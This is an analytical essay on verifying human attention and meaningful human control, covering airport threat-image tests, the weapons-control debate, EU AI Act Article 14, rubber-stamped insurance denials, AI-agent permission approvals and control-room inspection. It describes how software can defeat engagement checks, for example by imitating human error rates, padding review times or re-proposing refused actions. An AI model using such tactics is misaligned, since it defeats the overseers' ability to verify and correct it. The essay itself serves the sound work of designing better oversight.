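Operators may learn to recognize the tests. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 test images from their own airport, and the screeners judged 34% of them unrealistic. Some of the unrealistic images showed a bomb that seemed to pass through another object, or a gun lying on a small purse where no attacker would put it. A screener could score well by looking for odd pictures instead of weapons. If a third of the tests were so obvious that a half-attentive screener caught them all, and she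 caught half of the rest, she would pass the ten-event test 56% of the time.

Better images would solve much of this problem. Screeners judged only 8% of the tests unrealistic when the computer put the weapon inside a bag, compared with 65% when the weapon was among loose items in a tray. An airport can also retire the images that everyone catches. In the mammogram study, no radiologist reported recognizing an inserted case, but each saw only about eight, so they had little chance to learn what to look for. Screeners at the airport in Buser and colleagues' study saw hundreds of test images a year, and their hit rates rose over the four years. The data can't show whether the screeners had become more skilled or had just learned to recognize the images in the library.

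Another objection is that fake events are dangerous when the operator controls something that moves. A driver who swerves around a fake obstacle may hit a real car. By contrast, a fake bomb delays a screener by a few seconds, and she then checks the bag again without the fake image. In the mammogram study, the test cases had fictitious names, and radiologists were told that a case was a test only if they tried to file an abnormal report, so no false diagnosis reached a patient.

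A designer could insert only events that call for a harmless response, such as a symbol on the dashboard that the driver has to report. This would be safe, but it would bring back the "irrelevant task" that Jankovich criticized in 1972. A driver can be good at spotting symbols and still miss a lorry. Testing the driver in a simulator is also safe and can use realistic hazards, but it only shows what he can do when he knows he is being tested, not whether he is watching the road during a particular drive.

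Operators may also dismiss a real event as a test. If one bag in ten million contains a bomb and 2.9% contain a test image, screeners see 290,000 tests for every real bomb. TIP still works fairly well because the right response is the same in both cases and takes almost no effort. The screener presses a button, and the screen shows whether the threat is real. Tests like this would work less well for a train driver, who would lose several minutes by stopping for a signal he believed to be fake.

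Buser and colleagues also warn that screeners who meet threats only as test images may assume a bag is safe if they press the button and the screen shows that there was no test image, when the threat they saw may be real. They recommend frequent covert tests with real items, so that screeners expect some threats to be real.

### When software gives the answers

None of these remedies helps if software is doing the operator's work, because the test shows only that the task is being done, not that a human is doing it. A program that catches 95% of the inserted events passes the ten-event test with probability 0.999, which makes it slightly more likely to pass than an attentive human.

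Making the test harder favours the software:

| Pass mark | Human who catches 90% | Software that catches 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 98.7% | 99.9% |
| 9 of 10 | 74% | 91% |
| 10 of 10 | 35% | 60% |

The score depends only on the answers, so any source of the same answers gets the same score. A tester might investigate scores that look too good, but someone could set the program to ignore about one in 19 of the events it detected, so that it caught 90%, just like the human. The timing of the answers or the kinds of mistake might reveal the program until someone programmed it to imitate those as well.

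This can happen without anyone meaning to cheat. Suppose a screener gets a program that draws a box around suspicious objects. At first she checks every bag herself and treats the box as a second opinion. After the program has been nearly always right for some months, she presses the button whenever she sees a box and waves the other bags through. She is still in her seat with her eyes on the screen, and her hit rate has gone up from 90% to 95%. A manager who saw only the scores would conclude that she was paying more attention.

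If the airport only wants to find bombs, it should be pleased with the change, as a railway should be when positive train control stops a train at a red signal. But if the airport keeps the screener to catch what the program misses, her score is misleading, because nearly all of it comes from threats the program would have caught without her.

The tester can avoid this problem by using only events that the program is known to miss. A screener who just follows the boxes would catch none of them, while one who looks for herself might catch 70%, since these cases are probably hard for people too. If the pass mark is five out of ten, she would pass about 95% of the time, and the one who follows the boxes would always fail.

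Showing the operator events that a particular program misses but a person can catch is a good test of whether the person adds anything to that program. It works only if the tester knows which program the operator is using, and an operator who wanted to cheat could use a different one. It also becomes harder to run as the software improves, because the tester will find fewer such events.

### What it takes to show that a human answered

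The tester needs evidence that the answers came from the operator. A camera that confirms someone is in the seat doesn't provide it, because an operator can sit and watch while software answers, and so pass both the presence check and the performance test.

Airport checkpoints already provide some of this evidence. At the airport in Buser and colleagues' study, each screener logged in under her own name at a workstation next to the X-ray machine, and screeners usually changed positions about every 20 minutes. The machines had no automated explosive detection. The scores there probably reflect what humans saw, but because of the setting rather than the test. A supervisor working alone in a remote office could earn the same scores without looking at anything.

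A witnessed session, in which an inspector watches the operator handle test events without help, could supply the missing evidence. Half an hour a month would take six hours a year of the operator's time and at least as much of the inspector's. It would show that the operator can do the job unaided, but leave more than 99% of a full-time operator's hours unobserved.

The inspector could compare the operator's witnessed score with his usual one, since a large drop would suggest that the operator normally has help. But if he scores 95% with software and 90% without, the inspector would need about 220 events with software and 220 without before the gap was statistically significant. At an insertion rate of 2.9% and four seconds a bag, that means watching him for more than eight hours. Packing the events into a shorter session would make targets common, and people find common targets more easily,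 so the two scores would no longer be comparable.

Controlled equipment covers every shift rather than a sample of shifts. The operator works at a locked terminal that runs only approved software, and somebody independent of the employer holds the test answers. The employer has to buy the terminals, and inspectors have to keep checking that nobody has altered them. A locked terminal can't stop an operator from pointing a phone at the screen, so someone has to control what people bring into the room.

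The larger drawback may be reduced safety. If the locked terminal excludes a program that catches 95% of threats and leaves a human who catches 90%, the airport misses twice as many. It can avoid this by having the screener record her own answer before the terminal shows her the program's. Her unaided judgement is then on record, and the program can still catch what she missed. But screeners typically spend three to five seconds on a bag, so even two more seconds for a second look would lengthen each inspection by about half.

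## Meaningful human control: what the devices imply for verifying it

A baggage screener who records her own answer before seeing the program's shows what she thinks of the bag, but her judgement makes no difference if the conveyor follows the program regardless. To control a machine, a person has to determine what it does and be answerable for the result. Campaigners, philosophers and diplomats call this meaningful human control, though they disagree about who has to exercise it and when.

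### An idea from the debate over weapons

The idea of meaningful human control comes from arguments about weapons that choose their own targets. An early statement is *Killer Robots* (2013), a critique of British policy by the campaign group Article 36. The British government had told parliament that its weapons would always be under human control. But in a 2011 paper, the Ministry of Defence described a drone that finds targets and reports them to a supervisor, and said it would be "only a small technical step" to let the drone fire without human approval. The ministry thought this would be legal if the software applied the laws of war properly.

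Article 36 objected that "human control" on its own could mean very little, because a human sets some of the mission's parameters even for a fully autonomous weapon. It asked for meaningful control over each individual attack, with at least these requirements:

- Information: the operator and the planners know enough about the target area, the aims of the mission, the weapon's likely effects and why the system has suggested a particular target.
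- Action: a person starts the attack by a positive act.
- Accountability: the people who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for the outcome.

A person who launches a weapon that then makes several attacks, each needing fresh judgement, doesn't have meaningful control over them.

The requirement for a positive act would be easy to satisfy on its own. In a briefing for British MPs, Article 36 (2015) said that control had to be more than "a person pressing a button when instructed by a computer", which fairly describes an engineer answering a railway alerter.

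### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argued in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that policymakers and engineers lacked a detailed theory of what "meaningful human control" meant. They proposed two necessary conditions for it, tracking and tracing.

Tracking means that the whole system, people and machines together, responds to the human reasons that matter in the situation and to the relevant facts. If a commander wouldn't attack a building with children inside, a weapon under her control has to detect children and hold its fire. Even if the building has no children in it, the system fails this condition if it would have attacked with children inside.

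Their example of a failure is an image classifier that learned to distinguish wolves from huskies. It sorted new pictures correctly, but by detecting snow, because most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

An engagement check can fail in the same way as the Tangara's pedal, which responded to the weight of the driver's legs whether or not he was conscious.

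Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may hold them responsible for it. The same person has to understand both the system and their responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a weapon whose programmers know its limits but think the commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. None of them has meaningful control, even if they all mean well.

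The responsible person needn't be at the controls when the harm occurs. A drunk driver may be incapable of controlling his car when he crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving. Similarly, someone who made an earlier decision about an automated system may be the one in control of it. On this view, a commander who understood a weapon and chose carefully where to use it could keep control even if nobody was involved at the moment of attack. Article 36 disagrees and wants a person to start each attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders currently understand such weapons well enough, but they leave the possibility open.

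This disagreement affects what an inspector should look for. If control can lie with a designer or a commander, an inspector who relies on a camera pointed at the operator may be checking the wrong person. But a company can nearly always name an engineer who understood the system, so it is easier to claim that someone exercised control months ago in an office than to test that claim.

It also matters whose reasons the system tracks, and which ones. In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio apply the tracking condition to cars that either a person or software can drive, such as a Tesla with Autopilot. A driver who puts a weight on the steering wheel wants to read his messages and also to get home alive. The weight makes the car track his wish to read, possibly at the expense of his wish to get home alive.

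### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that bans or restricts weapons considered indiscriminate or excessively injurious. On September 4, 2026, after three years of work, a group of government experts agreed on a report setting out elements of a possible instrument. The text isn't binding, according to The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*.

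The report affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement. The group's chair told a later meeting that the report also included ways to exercise this control, accountability measures, and a requirement that people can understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect (machine transcript in United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*).

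The UN experts' final text leaves out several things that would have helped anyone verify human control. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says that Russia and the United States insisted on weakening the text, and that the final version doesn't mention predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, relaying the Washington Post, reports that the two delegations also removed a provision for humans to review AI-identified targets before an attack. The Post based its account of the closed talks on documents and three people familiar with the talks.

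Traceability in this sense is narrower than the philosophers' tracing condition, because a record of how a weapon chose its target doesn't show that anyone understood the weapon. But without such a record, an investigator would have much more trouble finding out whether anyone did.

The report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and lethally engage a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system". That wording doesn't specify how much a person has to do to count as intervening. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) adds that in a network of sensors and weapons, which component finds a target, which confirms it and which attacks it may change with the circumstances. An inspector might therefore be unable to say in advance which operators to examine.

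In November, the treaty's members gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the group did not get an immediate mandate to negotiate a binding one. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributes the compromise to opposition from big arms producers, including the United States, Russia and Israel.

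By late 2026, these governments had agreed that human control was necessary, but not on how to verify it. Russia said in September that each state should decide the forms and methods of control for itself. If that view prevails, a state could count a reflexive button press as control, and other states would have no common standard for objecting.

### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is more specific about oversight. Its Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or acts as a safety component in a city's water supply. Developers have to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate, the person overseeing the system must be able to:

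- understand its capacities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

Another article requires organizations that use the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Together, these rules cover much of what a person needs to intervene. But Article 14 is mainly about design, so a system can meet it by giving the operator a working override button, even if she never considers pressing it.

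For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, Article 14 also requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses.

These requirements were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but amendments that came into force that July delayed them. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to the high-risk uses the act lists, such as recruitment and water supply. They will apply from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as lifts.

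### Why a passed check doesn't establish control

A regulator could try to enforce such rules by requiring engagement checks. There is a simple argument that passing them wouldn't be enough:

1. A check verifies a proxy.
2. The proxy can occur without attention.
3. A person can pay attention without having the capacity to intervene.
4. An operator who can't intervene doesn't control the outcome.
5. So passing the check doesn't establish that the operator is in control.

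Almost by definition, a check verifies a proxy for human control, but some tests come close to measuring control itself. If an operator orders a pump to stop and it stops, the inspector has directly observed part of the operator's ability to intervene. A test that inserts events into the operator's task also measures the work itself, provided that a human, not software, responds to them. With either test, the inspector must still infer what happens at other times.

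The Tangara's pedal and the weighted steering wheel are good evidence that a proxy can occur without attention. The evidence that people answer alarms in their sleep is weaker, but the first two cases are enough to establish the point. They don't show how often a proxy occurs without attention, and for most devices nobody knows.

It is also easy to find operators who were attentive but unable to intervene. At Chase, the Amtrak engineer may have been too close to stop when his signal changed, however carefully he was watching it. The Swedish test-track drivers who hit an obstacle while looking at it are a less clear example, because many of them lacked a correct idea of what the car would do.

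The premise most open to dispute is that an operator who can't intervene doesn't control the outcome. A gunner can't recall a shell, but he controls where it goes by aiming it. On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, a designer or commander may likewise control a system through decisions made beforehand. The premise holds for an operator whose only contribution is to supervise a machine and step in when it goes wrong. If someone else claims to have exercised control earlier, checking the operator's engagement can't confirm or refute that claim.

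A pass therefore doesn't prove control, but it may still be useful evidence. Inspectors rarely have proof, so they need to know how much a pass or a failure should change their minds.

### What a failure tells an inspector

Suppose operators are in control in 950 of 1,000 checks. An operator who is in control passes 98% of the time, and one who isn't passes 60% of the time because the proxy is easy to produce.

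| | In control | Not in control |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | 931 | 30 |
| Fails | 19 | 20 |

Before the check, the inspector should think it 95% likely that a given operator is in control. A pass raises that to about 97%, but a failure lowers it to about 49%. She learns little from a pass on this weak check but a lot from a failure, which is a good reason to keep alerters and cameras even though people can defeat them.

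The numbers in this example are invented. A failed check is useful only if someone investigates it. About half of the failures here are false alarms, so an inspector who disciplined operators for every failure would often punish people who were doing their job properly. Operators would then have more reason to defeat the check, and its failures would become less informative.

### When layers fail together

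An employer might reply that it uses several checks, and that an inattentive operator is unlikely to pass them all. This is a strong reply if the checks fail for unrelated reasons.

But sometimes a single cause defeats every check. Let c be the share of lapses in which this happens. In the remaining lapses, let each of n checks miss with probability q, independently of the others. The share of lapses that every check misses is then

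c + (1 − c)qⁿ

The table uses a q of 10%.

| Number of checks | Missed if nothing defeats them all | Missed if one cause defeats them all in 2% of lapses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 11.8% |
| 2 | 1% | 3.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 2.0% |

When a single cause can defeat every check, adding a second check helps a lot, but adding a fourth does almost nothing. An employer with three checks would do better to look for what defeats all three than to buy another.

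A common cause can be physical, such as a power supply that all the sensors share or the tiredness that affected both men in the cab at Hinton. It can also be a program that answers the prompts, approves the requests and catches the inserted events, or an employer who wants a false pass and has access to all the equipment. A mistaken belief can be a common cause too, such as the Swedish drivers' trust in the car, which gaze and hand checks both miss.

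The EU requires two people to confirm a biometric match, but their judgements may not be independent. If the software shows both of them the same wrong face with a high confidence score, both may be inclined to accept it. Their judgements would be more independent if each compared the pictures before seeing the score, or if some of their cases were known mismatches.

Layers also have to check different parts of control. A pedal, a camera and a heart-rate sensor might together show that an operator is very likely present, awake and looking at her screen, but none of them can detect a disconnected stop button.

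A machine can sometimes enforce a safe outcome without verifying anything about the operator, as positive train control does when it stops a train at a red signal. That is enough when the law aims only to prevent a collision. But if the law requires a person to decide whether to shoot someone or whether to refuse to pay for medical treatment, leaving the decision to a machine would break the law even if the machine decided correctly.

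Enforced limits can be part of human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that an automated car that can't handle cyclists safely might remain under control if it ran only in a lane with no cyclists. Somebody would still have to understand the car's limits and answer for the decision to rely on the lane.

### 1.2 seconds per claim

A signature is one of the most common proxies for human control. In March 2023, the news organization ProPublica reported with The Capitol Forum on how the insurer Cigna rejected certain medical claims. A computer system flagged claims for tests and procedures that Cigna didn't accept for the patient's diagnosis, and a company doctor then signed the denials. According to company records, Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said that doctors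 signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 claims take 100 hours. If the doctors had spent even two minutes on each, they would have needed 10,000 hours.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that the system sped up payment for routine tests and used simple code sorting rather than AI. It also said that the review didn't deny anyone treatment because it took place after patients had received their care.

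This reply answers some possible charges against the company. A patient can't lose a test she has already had, though she may have to pay for it. But the reply doesn't show that a doctor considered each claim, and 1.2 seconds is too short to read a medical file. Doctors may have examined a few claims properly, but to average 1.2 seconds they must then have spent even less time on the others.

Cigna's best defence on control might be that its doctors exercised judgement when they drew up the list of acceptable diagnoses. If a doctor understood the list and its likely mistakes, and accepted responsibility for the results, this could satisfy the tracing condition. But the signature on each denial would then add nothing, and this defence would not satisfy a rule that requires a doctor to judge each case. Regulators told ProPublica that they expected medical directors to examine patients' records.

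Review time is useful mainly as evidence against control. A doctor who spends one second on a file can't have read it, but a doctor who appears to spend five minutes may have stepped away. If an insurer's inspectors required two minutes per file, a program could wait two minutes before submitting each signature.

### Approving an AI agent's requests

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task in many steps, such as editing files and running commands, and it may ask the user's permission before taking some of them. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of the agent's permission requests. The company warned that constant requests lead people to stop reading closely what they approve, and it introduced a mode in which software makes most of these decisions.

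The warning is plausible, but the 93% approval rate alone doesn't show that users had stopped reading. If nearly all the requests were harmless, a careful user would approve nearly all of them. If an agent makes 1,000 requests, 50 of them harmful, two users could each refuse 70, one after reading every request and the other at random, and both would have approved 93%.

| | Careful user | Random user |
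|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 45 | 3 or 4 |
| Harmless requests refused | 25 | 66 or 67 |
| Harmful requests approved | 5 | 46 or 47 |
| Overall approval rate | 93% | 93% |

The users have the same approval rate, but the random user lets through about nine times as many harmful requests. To tell the users apart, an inspector has to know which requests were harmful and how often each user refused them. Approval times would also help, since nobody can assess a long command in a fifth of a second.

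A user can also oversee an agent without approving each step. In February 2026 Anthropic published figures on how people's use of Claude Code changes with experience. New users let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the work that the agent does in response to one message.)

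Anthropic interpreted this as a shift from approving individual actions to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. That would be a sensible way to supervise an agent that is usually right, as long as the user can undo its mistakes. But people who are still using a tool after 750 sessions may have been different from the start, and may give it harder tasks that need more interruptions. The figures also don't measure how many harmful actions users failed to interrupt. Anthropic collected the figures itself and has a commercial interest in agents that can work with fewer interruptions.

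### Inspecting a control room

Suppose a law requires humans to run the control room of a city's water supply. A program proposes about 200 changes a day to pumps and valves, and an operator approves or refuses each one. An inspector has to find out whether humans are really running the control room. The table lists what she could ask for.

| Claim | Evidence to ask for | How it could be false | What would remain unproved |
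|---|---|---|---|
| Presence: a person is at the desk | Unannounced visits, and door records compared with video | A colleague signs in for someone who is absent | That the person is awake |
| Response: she reacts when prompted | Replies to prompts at irregular times | She replies out of habit, or a program replies for her | That she knows what the pumps are doing |
| Attention: she is following the process | Her account, with the screens off, of the current state and recent changes, plus inserted faults | A colleague briefs her, or software finds the faults | That she could do anything about a real fault |
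| Capacity to intervene: an order to stop takes effect | An unannounced order, with the result measured at the pump | The order works only in test mode, or someone alters the equipment later | That she would know when to give the order |
| Capacity to intervene: she has the time, knowledge and authority | Timed drills, and records of how managers treated operators who stopped the system | The drills are easier than real faults, or managers punish stops informally | That she would go against the program's advice |
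| Meaningful human control: her decisions determine what happens | Refused proposals, compared with what the pumps then did | Managers set a quota of refusals, or the program repeats a proposal until someone approves it | That she judged the proposals she approved |
| Meaningful human control: someone is answerable | A named person who can explain the program's limits and has the power to withdraw it | That person signs without understanding | That he or she would really be held to account after an accident |

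The inspector should test the stop order early, because the test is easy to run and a failure shows that the operator isn't in control, however closely she watches the pumps. The inspector should measure the flow of water at the pump rather than rely on the control-room screen, which may show only that the program received the order, and should also check that the program doesn't restart the pump a minute later.

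An operator with a working stop control may still be unable to stop a machine in time. Suppose a pump starts to overheat and will be seriously damaged in four minutes. The operator takes 45 seconds to notice, two minutes to work out what is wrong and one minute to get a manager's permission, and the pump takes 40 seconds to stop, for a total of 4 minutes and 25 seconds. If she didn't need permission, the pump would stop after 3 minutes and 25 seconds, before the damage occurred. The employer could restore her ability to intervene in time by removing the permission requirement, without buying new equipment.

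The inspector could have the operators switch off the program and run the pumps by hand for an hour, so that the city still gets water. This would show whether they can still do the work. Bainbridge thought people would lose that skill if they only monitored. The test should use whoever is on duty, because an employer with a week's notice could bring in its most experienced staff. It should also take place when a mistake would do little harm, which means it may not show how the operators would cope in an emergency.

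Refusals are harder to interpret than stops. The program makes about 6,000 proposals in a 30-day month. If one in 200 is wrong and the operators catch 70% of those, they should refuse about 21. A month without any refusals would then be strong evidence that nobody was judging the proposals. But if only one proposal in 10,000 is wrong, equally careful operators would have about a two-thirds chance of refusing nothing all month. An inspector who doesn't know how often the program is wrong can't tell diligent operators with a very good program from operators who approve everything.

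She could find out by having independent engineers review a sample of past proposals, including some that the operators approved. If the engineers find serious errors among the approved ones, the operators missed them. If they find none in 300 approved proposals, the true error rate among approved proposals is probably below 1%, because a 1% rate would produce at least one error in a sample that size about 95% of the time. But a rate just below 1% would still mean nearly 60 bad changes a month, so for a water supply she would need a much larger sample.

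The inspector should also check what happened after each refusal. If an operator refused to open a valve at two o'clock and the program opened it at five past, her refusal had no effect. If the program made the same proposal on the next shift and another operator approved it, the inspector should ask whether he knew about the earlier refusal and the reason for it.

The inspector could test whether anyone meets the tracing condition by asking the engineer responsible for the program to predict what it will propose in several unusual situations, then running it on them. Correct predictions would be good evidence that he understands the program's limits, at least in situations like those, and wrong ones would suggest that he doesn't. She would then have to establish that he accepts responsibility for the program and can take it out of service. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that designers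 have a duty not to make it unduly difficult for users to check whether a system lets them do what they ought to do. If the supplier refuses to let anyone run the program on invented cases, the operators in the control room may all be alert and still have no way to show that they understand what they are approving.
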